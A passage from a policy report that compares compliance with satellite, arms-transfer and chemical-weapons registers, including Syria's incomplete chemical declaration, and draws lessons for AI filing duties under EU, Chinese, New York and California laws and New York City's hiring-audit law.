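The more basic problem is that one side's report is often missing. By October 2025, 50 (44%) of the 113 Arms Trade Treaty members that owed a report for 2024 had published one. If exporters and importers were equally likely to publish, both sides' reports would be public for about 20% of deals between members (44% of 44%). The treaty's secretariat and members can also read the restricted reports, so they could compare about 41% of these deals. Confidentiality therefore roughly halves the number of deals that outsiders can check. These figures are rough because large traders may report more or less often than small ones.

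Comparing total exports with total imports doesn't solve this problem, because many of the largest importers are outside the treaty and don't have to report under it.

Chemical trade allows a similar check. For Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer, so a discrepancy can show up before the chemical is shipped. These transfers are rare, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero recorded only one into the UK in 2025. For the less dangerous schedules, governments declare national import and export totals after the year ends, and differences in counting rules can produce mismatches. The UK counts even tiny amounts, so a small British export may be missing from the buyer's country's import total if that country only counts amounts above a minimum.

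Libya and its supplier apparently both failed to declare a stock of chemical weapons. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004. After it collapsed in 2011, the new authorities found and declared 517 artillery shells and eight aerial bombs, holding 1.3 tonnes of sulphur mustard. The U.S. State Department believes that Iran supplied them in 1987. The shells' cases have Persian markings and a number that is probably a production date in 1986. Each party to the Convention must declare any chemical weapons it has transferred or received since 1946, but Iran has never declared such a transfer. In December 2012, the OPCW asked all members for information about the weapons' origin, and Iran didn't respond.

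The Americans may be wrong about Iran, but Libya certainly had the shells, and its earlier declaration did not include them. Comparing declarations could not have revealed the shells, because neither country had declared them.

### Inspecting declared plants

Inspectors can check facts that tracking and trade data would not reveal, such as what a plant makes and how much. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections in 2024 and again in 2025, compared with an annual 241 before the pandemic. About 130 of the 200 were at plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals.

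Under the Convention, the OPCW chooses which Schedule 2 sites to inspect by considering how dangerous the chemical is and what the plant does with it, and gives 48 hours' notice. It selects Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemical plants partly at random, with weights for geography and for what it knows about each site, and gives five days' notice. Its yearly limit for inspecting Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemical plants in each country is three plus 5% of the country's declared sites of both kinds, up to a maximum of 20.

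In 2024, 70 organisations in the UK declared Schedule 3 or unscheduled chemicals. If each had one site, the limit was six visits, and the UK received six. In 2025 it received three, plus one visit to its Schedule 1 laboratory and one to its store of old chemical weapons, both at Porton Down.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero has also published the number of declaring organisations and inspections for every year since 1997. Dividing one by the other shows how often each kind of organisation could expect a visit:

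| Chemicals declared | Inspections, 1997–2025 | Average time between visits to one organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 48 | About 7 years |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 93 | About 33 years |

The OPCW evidently concentrates on the riskier chemicals, which seems sensible. But a company that makes unscheduled chemicals could misstate its production for decades before an inspector came. The second average is somewhat too long to reflect current practice, because UK inspections of these plants didn't start until 2003.

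During a visit, inspectors check that the plant's activities are consistent with its declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They can take samples for analysis, as they did at one British plant in each of the past two years. They left no issue unresolved at any of the five British sites they visited in 2025. This is good evidence that those sites' declarations were sound, although a count of unresolved issues excludes any mistakes the company corrected during the visit.

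Inspectors choose which sites to visit from a list that governments have given them. Visiting more of those sites raises the chance of catching a false declaration, but routine visits never reach an undeclared plant. Inspectors might still get a lead on one, for example from purchase records that name an unfamiliar supplier. In Burma's case, though, the United States identified the four undeclared industrial plants.

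A government that declares nothing can avoid routine inspection entirely. By the end of 2021, Tonga hadn't filed its first declaration, which was due in July 2003, so the OPCW couldn't carry out any of its checks there. Tonga presumably has little to inspect, but the same would apply to a country with a large chemical industry.

### What companies risk

A company that hides a plant or lies about its output can be fined only under national law, which the Convention requires every member to adopt. Inspectors cannot impose fines themselves.

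British law requires companies to supply information and to let OPCW inspectors in. The 1998 US law implementing the Convention set civil fines of up to $5,000 for wilfully failing to submit a required report and up to $25,000 for obstructing an inspection. Inflation adjustments have since raised both. Anyone who knowingly commits either offence can also go to prison for up to a year.

The original fines are small for a chemical manufacturer, so the threat of prosecution probably matters more. The difference between the two fines makes some sense, because a company may miss a report by accident but turns inspectors away deliberately.

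Many countries may not have even these penalties. As of July 2021, 74 of the Convention's 192 members had not told the OPCW that their laws covered all the basic measures, which include penalties, controls on chemical transfers and a national authority. Some of the 74 may have had penalties but lacked another measure. Most were small or poor countries, though the list also included Iraq, Nigeria and Venezuela. In a country without penalties, officials have to rely on a company's goodwill to get its production figures.

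### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 under threat of military force, a month after a sarin attack on Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. President Bashar al-Assad's government filed its declaration in October, listing 26 locations and, in its final form, 27 production facilities. The declared chemicals left the country in 2014 for destruction abroad. By June 2018 inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared production facility, so the declaration alone gave no sign that any of the programme remained.

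The OPCW doubted the declaration almost from the start. In April 2014 it set up a team to investigate the gaps, and the evidence that the team and other investigators gathered over the next seven years strongly suggested that Syria had left things out:

- Samples from November 2018 contained a chemical that could be a breakdown product of a nerve agent. Samples from September 2020 showed a nerve agent in a large vessel. Syria didn't adequately explain either result.
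- Investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, about three years after the declared chemicals had left. The raw materials were consistent with those in Syria's declared stockpile, and the investigators knew of nobody else who had used the same ones.
- Syria insisted that it had no documents about the programme's history, which is hard to believe of a programme with 27 production facilities.

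According to the U.S. State Department, the team's work compelled Syria to declare more activities and several more sites, and the government amended its declaration many times. But the same government wrote both the original declaration and the amendments. At the end of 2021, 20 of the 24 issues the team had raised were still open.

Pressure from other governments achieved little. In July 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues, but Syria did neither. In April 2021, the Convention's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, the first time they had done this to any country. A few months later, Syria began refusing visas to inspectors.

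Syria also moved evidence. The OPCW had told it not to touch two chlorine cylinders from a 2018 attack on the town of Douma. In July 2021, Syria reported that an air strike had destroyed both at a military site about 40 miles from where inspectors had last seen them.

After Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors back in. In the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the director-general wrote that more than 100 locations, in addition to the 26 declared ones, may have been involved in chemical weapons activities. Most of these still needed a visit. Between March 2025 and May 2026, inspectors visited more than 20 locations, including some of the declared ones, and concluded that at least four of those visited might have to be declared. At that pace, visiting the rest would take about five more years.

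Syria's new government gave inspectors the access, documents and willing interviewees they had lacked. In January 2026 it handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. Samples from buried barrels tested positive for a chemical warfare agent. Even with the government's cooperation, only 11 of the 23 people on the inspectors' list were available for interviews, according to the OPCW's January 2026 report on Syria.

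Knowing where to look wasn't always enough either. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes what happened at a military base near Aleppo:

1. In August 2025, experts from Assad's programme told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at the base, which could count as chemical weapons.
2. Inspectors and Syrian officials postponed a visit because the area wasn't safe. The OPCW advised Syria to keep the cylinders where they were.
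3. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders had gone.
4. The next day, Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.
5. At the scrapyard, inspectors saw parts that may have come from gas cylinders.

Syria opened an investigation. People who wanted scrap metal may have caused the loss by mistake, but inspectors may now never learn what the cylinders contained.

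The main discovery came in May 2026, at several undeclared sites in the north of Syria's coastal region and the centre of the country. Inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, puts the number of munitions at more than 70. Hammoud (2026), in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, an article for Syria's state news agency, reports that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta and that the bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Syria then added the following to its declaration:

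- another production facility
- a chemical used to make nerve agents
- empty chemical munitions
- two storage facilities.

The state news agency has an interest in making the new government look cooperative, but independent reporting supports the central facts. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) also reports that the OPCW confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. Another article from the state agency, Jeles's *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (2026), reports that Syria had given the OPCW around 100,000 documents by October.

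*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a "100-percent accurate declaration" of the country's chemical weapons is possible. He blamed Israeli air strikes, among other things. After Assad fell, Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites to keep extremists from seizing what was there, and the strikes may have destroyed evidence.

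While Assad was still in power, samples, inconsistencies and the sarin attacks were enough to show that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but not where the missing weapons were. To find them, inspectors needed insiders and documents, which in both Syria and Libya became available only when the government changed.

### The unused challenge inspection

Because a government might leave a site off its declaration, the Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government has no right to refuse, and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope.

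No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States, which has accused Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria of breaking the Convention, prefers to try diplomacy first. After the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, it and 44 other countries used a milder procedure to send Russia formal questions. A month later they wrote again to complain that Russia hadn't answered.

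The OPCW can't start a challenge inspection itself. In March 2026, its director-general told the Executive Council that he had received no "sufficiently substantiated request" for further action on alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, and that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative. A search for undeclared sites therefore depends on a government requesting one, and each government has to weigh a request against its other interests.

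A government has several reasons to hesitate to request an inspection. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site. The accused government may retaliate with a request of its own, and if inspectors find nothing, it will claim that it has been cleared. Inspectors could easily find nothing even if the accusation is true, because the accused government can take up to 108 hours after they enter the country to let them into the site. They can watch the exits for part of that time, but they can't see what left before they started watching.

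The possibility of a challenge may discourage some governments from hiding a plant, so the lack of requests doesn't prove that the procedure is useless. It is hard to tell whether deterrence is working, because a government that was deterred would look the same as one that never planned to cheat.

More frequent challenge inspections might not have exposed Syria's weapons. The agreement that brought Syria into the Convention already entitled inspectors to "unfettered access" to sites and people, which is broader than the access a challenge inspection gives to a single site. Inspectors still didn't know which of more than 100 places to visit, and the government could keep them out by withholding visas.

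## Which causes explain the three records, and how far they apply to AI

The three records failed for different reasons. Arms reports go missing mostly where no one in the government is clearly responsible for filing them. The most persistent gaps in the satellite register come from unclear rules about who must file, and Syria's chemical declaration was false because its government was hiding weapons. The lack of penalties made each of these problems worse. The lessons about wording and responsibility should apply fairly well to AI. The lessons about catching omissions apply better to chips and data centres than to AI models, because models are files that their holders can copy.

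### Five explanations

Each of the usual explanations predicts a pattern that the records can confirm or contradict.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Satellites | Arms transfers | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak administrative capacity | Small and poor states fail most | Poor fit: the US forgot whole batches | Good fit for the treaty, poor fit for the voluntary register's decline | Partial fit: states with large industries are more punctual |
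| Unclear duties | Failures cluster where the text is vague, in rich states too | Good fit: shared launches, "general function" | Good fit for vague entries, poor fit for missing reports | Poor fit: states miss a clear deadline |
| No benefit from filing | States drop the filings that nobody uses | Partial fit: some states avoid a role that brings responsibility | Good fit: nil reports fell most | Little evidence |
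| Secrecy | Military items are missing or vague | Good fit for vague entries, poor fit for missing ones | Partial fit: withheld quantities, few Middle Eastern reports | Good fit for Syria, poor fit for late filing |
| No check or penalty | Filing is worst where failure is hardest to notice or punish | Partial fit: coverage is high, but known gaps persist | Partial fit: can't explain why similar states differ | Partial fit: routine inspections miss undeclared sites |

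The capacity explanation works better if "capacity" means an office with a routine for filing reports, rather than money. The United States is rich but forgot to report two months of launches, while Benin and Sierra Leone filed their arms reports on time. But this explanation is easy to abuse, because anyone can see that a state filed and then conclude that it had a good routine. A fair test has to identify the responsible office before checking whether the reports arrive.

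The Arms Trade Treaty's initial report covers laws and control lists and requires no data on transfers. Yet according to Nijs, 22 of the 116 members that owed the report had not filed it by August 2026, and only one report had arrived in the previous year. Trouble collecting customs records can't explain the 22 missing reports, but low priority or a lack of responsible staff could.

Governments rarely give their own reasons. For *Understanding ATT Reporting Challenges* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025), researchers sent a questionnaire to treaty members that had trouble reporting, and two returned it. From these replies and a decade of earlier work, Stohl and Bramlett conclude that a lack of resources and capacity is the basic problem behind many failures to report. Other obstacles they list are confusion about nil reports, staff turnover and laws against publishing the information.

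They add that some governments choose not to report because they worry about how basic their arms controls are. An outsider would probably assume that such a government lacks the capacity to report, when it could report but prefers not to. Lack of capacity may therefore explain somewhat less of the non-reporting than it appears to.

Weak capacity is also hard to separate from low benefit. An office with two officials and ten reports to write will drop the reports that matter least to it, so both explanations are true. The better response to the UN's small-arms questionnaire suggests that low benefit matters too.

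### Two theories of treaty compliance

Scholars disagree about whether states usually break treaties by accident or on purpose. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) assumes that states tend to keep their commitments. Officials save effort by following an existing rule instead of weighing the pros and cons each time. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and they feel some obligation to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can prove this assumption, because there is no sound way to measure compliance with treaties in general.

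Deliberate violations are rare, in their view. They trace most failures to three circumstances:

- The treaty's language is ambiguous.
- The state lacks the capacity to do what it promised.
- The social or economic changes that the treaty requires take time.

They attribute missing reports in particular to "a low domestic priority or deficient bureaucratic capacity". Other members tend to treat a missing report as a technical lapse unless the treaty depends on reporting. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did depend on it. Four years after governments signed the protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the main chemicals, as required. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. The members and the secretariat then worked hard to get the missing data, with some success.

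Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, much as the police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. By that standard, the arms register is still adequate if many small importers are missing from it, but a chemical declaration is inadequate if it omits even one weapons plant.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may show only that a treaty requires little. They imagine a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts. Orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But those orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments can likewise choose treaties they can easily keep.

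Downs and his co-authors therefore ask about a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how much it changes what states would have done without it. A deeper treaty gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs a harsher punishment to hold. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if each state would answer a violation by suspending cooperation for two periods. Even the threat of permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the link between depth and punishment holds for other numbers too.

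Downs and colleagues' best example for registers is oil pollution. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges far exceeded the limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep the water that steadies the ship away from the oil. A tanker without the right certificate could be barred from ports or detained, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. Nearly every owner complied. They stress the threat of detention, but tanks are also much easier to inspect than discharges in mid-ocean. The penalty and the ease of inspection changed at the same time, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

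Chayes and Chayes explain most of the missing filings better than Downs and his co-authors do. Registers are shallow by the Downs definition, since reporting a satellite that others can already track changes almost nothing. The Downs theory would therefore predict high compliance even without penalties. Yet many governments need to do little more than tick a box to report to the arms register, and most don't. This doesn't refute the theory, which is mainly about treaties that make states cut back something harmful, such as tariffs or weapons.

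The argument about depth is more convincing for Syria. To declare truthfully, Belgium had to do some paperwork, while Assad's government would have had to give up its remaining chemical weapons. The depth of a requirement can therefore depend on who is filing. An AI developer would have little reason to hide a model's name, but much more reason to hide a test result that could stop the model's release.

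The time-lag explanation fits the evidence less well. It explains why members such as Paraguay cleared a backlog, but it also predicts that filing improves as governments get used to a scheme, and participation in the voluntary register fell.

### Studies of other reporting duties

The most useful statistical study concerns the UN Convention against Torture, whose members must report regularly on how they carry it out. Governments have an obvious reason to avoid this duty. Between 1988 and January 2012, the treaty's committee received 313 of the 506 reports due, and only 19 arrived by the deadline. Creamer and Simmons (2015), in *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, used 364 observations to estimate how various factors change the odds that a government files a report at all, holding the other factors constant. Converted from their coefficients, the main results are:

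| Factor | Odds of filing multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Ten percentage points more reporting in the state's region | About 1.8 |
| A national human rights institution | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Acceptance of complaints from individuals | 4.0 to 4.8 |
| A recent change to democracy | About 0.4 |
| Income per person, torture record, level of democracy | No clear effect |

If a government without a human rights institution had a 50% chance of filing, a similar government with one would have a chance of about 75%. These institutions are official bodies that promote human rights, and their job includes helping with such reports. The result supports the idea that having an office assigned to the task matters more than national wealth.

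This isn't proof, however, because a government that sets up such a body may simply care more about human rights, as Creamer and Simmons acknowledge. The income result is imprecise. In one version of the model, the 95% range for a country ten times richer runs from half the odds of filing to 2.4 times the odds. Rich countries also tend to have neighbours that report, so the regional factor may absorb part of the effect of wealth.

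Creamer and Simmons interpret the regional result as governments copying their neighbours, but training by a regional organisation would produce the same pattern. Either explanation could account for the rise and collapse of African filings with the arms register.

Governments with widespread torture filed about as readily as those with no reported cases. This is good evidence that secrecy affects what governments report more than whether they report. Creamer and Simmons also scored each report for how openly it discussed laws and practices and whether it included relevant data. New democracies filed less often, but their reports were unusually candid. So a register that attracts more filings won't necessarily get more candid ones.

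In a later article, *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons argue that reports help groups inside a country press its government to comply. Reports would then be useful even when foreign governments ignore them, though some governments could also become less willing to file. Torture reports are long accounts that a committee discusses with officials in person, so they may attract attention that a table of satellites would not.

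### What three cases can't settle

There are more explanations than schemes, so comparing the schemes can't show which explanation is right. Comparing states within a scheme is more reliable, because they face the same rules. But this can't show the effect of penalties, because no state in the satellite or arms schemes faces one for failing to file.

The three schemes are also a biased sample. Governments agreed to them, kept them going and documented them unusually well, whereas a register that negotiators rejected as too intrusive left no filing record. Downs and his co-authors similarly argue that high compliance may reflect how little an agreement demands. This applies to AI too, because governments might comply with a shallow register but refuse a demanding one.

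The members and the stakes differ too. The chemical scheme covers nearly every country and bans a kind of weapon, while the Arms Trade Treaty lacks some of the largest arms exporters and the satellite register mostly concerns states with satellites. The chemical scheme also combines inspections, a specialised staff, fixed deadlines, prescribed contents and confidentiality, and its detailed declarations could come from any or all of these. We can't separate their effects without something like a register that has inspections but no deadline, and none of the three is like that.

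Part of the chemical scheme's advantage also comes from its counting rules. For 2024, 77% of the chemical declarations received were on time, while Nijs's figure of 44% for the Arms Trade Treaty is a share of all reports due. The 50 on-time treaty reports were 64% of the 78 received, so using the same measure for both schemes cuts the gap from 33 percentage points to 13. The chemical scheme's staff and inspectors may therefore have improved punctuality only a little, even if they improved detail a lot.

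### The case against applying the lessons to AI

A national AI register would deal with companies, whereas most of the treaty evidence concerns governments. A legislature can fine a company or ban its product, and a large developer has lawyers whose job is to meet filing duties. Grenada's missing arms reports are therefore weak evidence of how such a company would behave. The treaty evidence is more relevant to an international register, where governments would again have to collect and pass on the data. As Chayes and Chayes point out, a treaty aimed at private activity needs national laws, competent regulators and technical judgement before it changes anything.

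Models are also harder to define than satellites, few of which are doubtful cases. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, thousands of people can alter the model and publish their own versions. The register then needs a rule for when an altered copy counts as a new model, and the doubtful cases could easily outnumber the clear ones. Chips don't have this problem because each is a physical object with a maker and a buyer, so comparing reports from both sides could work at least as well for chips as it does for arms.

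Filing speed also matters more for AI. A tank may serve for decades, so an annual report on it stays useful for a long time. Suppose a developer replaces its main model every six months and files three months after each release. The current model would be missing from the register half the time, even though every filing was as quick as the chemical scheme requires.

Rivalry gives companies and governments more to hide. Training methods are worth a great deal to competitors, and a government may not want other countries to know about its military models. If Downs and his co-authors are right, a register that covered such facts would need stronger enforcement than the satellite register has. The arms schemes also involve rivals, who have usually left out the sensitive figures and filed the rest. AI filings could follow the same pattern, but the three records contain nothing quite like a race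 between private companies whose main asset is what they know.

The most serious difficulty is establishing how many things should be registered. Anyone can list the models that companies offer to the public, but outsiders can't see a training run inside a data centre or a model that a company uses only internally. Large data centres are more like Burma's fertiliser plants, because outsiders can find them but can't easily measure what they do.

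### The case for applying them

The most common failures happened because an official forgot to send a batch, or because a box on a form was worded so loosely that almost any answer would do. These causes had little to do with satellites, rifles or chemicals, so they could affect AI registries too.

Responsibility for a model, like responsibility for a launch, can also be divided. One company may train the model, another may adapt it, and a third may own the data centre. Unless the rules name one of them, each may reasonably expect another to file, as happened with the New Skies satellites.

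An international AI filing would pass through the same chain of offices, and a threshold based on training compute would work much like the tonnage threshold for chemical plants.

On balance, the lessons about rules, forms and offices are the safest to apply to AI registries. Whether the lessons about detection apply depends on what the registry covers, and the lessons about poor countries' administrations matter mainly if governments do the filing.

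### Predictions that survive

These predictions assume a register like the three schemes, in which those responsible report and outsiders check little of what they report. The predictions are in order from most to least certain.

1. Very likely, forms that leave terms such as "intended use" undefined will attract many entries too vague to use. This happened with satellites and arms even in rich countries that had nothing to hide.
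2. Very likely, a model register's own compliance figures will look better than its coverage, because of the missing total. The difference should be smaller for large data centres.
3. Likely, some models will go unregistered because the companies involved each expect another to file. The evidence comes almost entirely from satellites, but the cause is a gap in the rules that AI laws could easily repeat.
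4. Likely, governments with no office responsible for filing will account for most of the missing reports in a worldwide register. In a national register of large developers, weak capacity will explain few of them.
5. More likely than not, companies will file more reliably if they need proof of filing to do business. The tanker rules support this, but they also made violations easier to see.
6. More likely than not, filing will decline after the first few years if it is voluntary and nobody uses the entries. The UN arms register declined this way, whereas most of the Arms Trade Treaty's first filers kept going.
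7. It is close to a toss-up whether secrecy will lead mainly to withheld details or to missing entries. Withheld details were the commoner result for satellites, but leaving out an unreleased model could hide the fact that it exists.

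## How well existing AI filing duties have been met

Few AI filing duties have been in force long enough to judge, and those few show many of the same failures as the treaty schemes. In New York City, researchers found the required bias audits at only 18 of 391 employers, and couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law. Britain's register of government algorithms hardly grew in the first nine months after filing became compulsory. China has collected thousands of filings, probably because companies need one to reach the public. The newest American state laws on the largest models have no compliance record yet, and the federal duty that preceded them lasted less than fifteen months.

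### Laws on the largest models

By December 2026, the EU, China and three US states had created the main filing duties for AI companies. The US federal government had created one and dropped it.

| Law | What companies must file | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, largest models | Notice to the European Commission | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Entry in an EU database | In effect delayed to December 2027 or later |
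| China's filing rules | Details of public-facing algorithms and models | In force since 2022 |
| US executive order | Reports on training, security and tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration, published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
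| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 created the federal duty. Under its terms, as summarized by the research group Convergence Analysis (2024), a company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, who held the model's weights and how it protected them. It also had to share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too. No model at the time had used that much training compute, so there was little to report at first. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

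One president created the federal AI filing duty and the next removed it. None of the three treaty schemes has failed in this way, because no single government can abolish them.

New York rewrote its RAISE Act before any company had to comply. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments in March 2026. The delay may have been worthwhile, since vague duties caused many of the gaps in the satellite register.

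The amendments also cut duplication. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer can write one set for both. The developer must still meet two deadlines for reporting safety incidents.

New York has already opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue. Neither New York's law nor Illinois's has a compliance record yet, because both start in 2027.

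California's law has been in force for eleven months. Anyone can check a developer's website to see whether it has published a safety framework. A missing incident report is much harder to notice, since the company may be the only one that knows about the incident.

The EU duty is similarly hard for outsiders to check. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the compute used to train a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations, or after the developer knows that it will. An outsider who suspects that a notice is missing must first estimate how much compute the developer used.

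### The EU database and the systems that exempt themselves

The AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as choosing whom to hire or who gets a loan. A company that sells a system for one of these uses must register it in an EU database. If the company concludes that its system poses no significant risk, most of the Act's requirements don't apply, but the company must still register it.

This second duty works much like a nil report. Without it, an official who found no entry for a hiring tool couldn't tell whether the company had exempted the tool or ignored the law. The Commission proposed dropping the duty, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps it and calls it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

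The same regulation shortened the entry, however. It will still show which exemption a company claims, but companies no longer have to summarise why they consider the system low-risk or list the countries where they sell it. National authorities can still request the full assessment and use the register to find out whom to ask, so the EU has kept the more valuable half of the duty. Journalists and researchers can't request the assessment, and they lose the only part of the entry that might have shown them that a company's reasons were weak.

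The EU also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation that sets these dates doesn't mention the article on registration. But the duty to register presumably has nothing to apply to until the definition takes effect, so the database can't have a meaningful compliance record yet.

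Even then, its coverage will start out low. The rules don't apply to systems already on the market unless their makers significantly change the design. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore stay out of the database for years. The satellite register has a similar gap for early American launches.

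### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when companies may exempt themselves without telling anyone. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants has had to get the tool independently audited for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must notify applicants that it uses the tool and post a summary of the audit on its website, but the city doesn't collect the audits.

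In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 students to act as job seekers and look for these documents five months after the law took effect. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and only one of them may owe an audit. Each decides for itself which side of the line it is on. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that investigators can count the employers that complied but not those that didn't. They list several reasons why a search might find nothing, and only some of these are violations:

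| What the employer may have done | Would this break the law? |
|---|---|
| Used no automated hiring tool | No |
| Used one without having heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| Decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| Used a covered tool while waiting for an auditor | Yes |
| Had the audit done but kept the results private | Yes |
| Sent applicants the notice by email or post | No, but it still has to post the audit |
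| Posted the documents somewhere obscure | Probably, since the law requires conspicuous posting |

The OPCW's list of chemical declarations likewise doesn't show whether a missing country had nothing to declare or failed to file. New York could reduce this doubt by requiring nil reports. If every large employer had to state whether it used a covered tool, failing to answer would itself be a violation, and a false answer would be easier to punish than a misreading of the rules that the employer never disclosed.

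Many of the 391 employers were probably still breaking the law. They could all have complied only if about 95% of them used no covered tool. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many employers use one, but surveys suggest that AI is widespread in hiring.

Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit private, because applicants' lawyers could use it as evidence of discrimination. The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

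In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. The fines only weakly discourage this, since they run up to $1,500 a day per violation, or about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost far more. Some governments have likewise avoided registering satellites to escape responsibility for them.

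A longer search found little more. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, while more than 98% use software to track applicants. The gap somewhat overstates noncompliance, because not all of that software falls under the law and not all of those companies hire in New York.

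Gerchick and colleagues also noticed that some employers and auditors posted each year's audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the old results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. The UN registers have largely avoided this problem. A central register keeps its old entries by default, but a law that relies on companies' own websites has to require companies to keep their old audits online.

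Enforcement did little to close the gaps. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city otherwise relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff called its hotline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right department.

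Like chemical inspectors, the city's reviewers checked only those who had filed, so an employer that posted no audit was less likely to be caught than one that posted a flawed audit. The city has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

### Filing as a condition of business in China

China's system is called Beian, a general term for putting something on record with the authorities. It covers recommendation algorithms, chatbots, image generators and other AI services that the public can use. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) counts 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 companies and other organisations in the entries that China's internet regulator had published by November 2025. Most of the growth came after mid-2023, and about 87% of the entries involve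 generative AI.

According to Convergence Analysis, the first rules gave providers ten days after release to file. In practice, providers now have to file to reach customers. Some app stores have removed apps that had not complied, and now ask for a registration number before listing a new one. A company that doesn't file also risks fines, and in extreme cases the people responsible could face prosecution.

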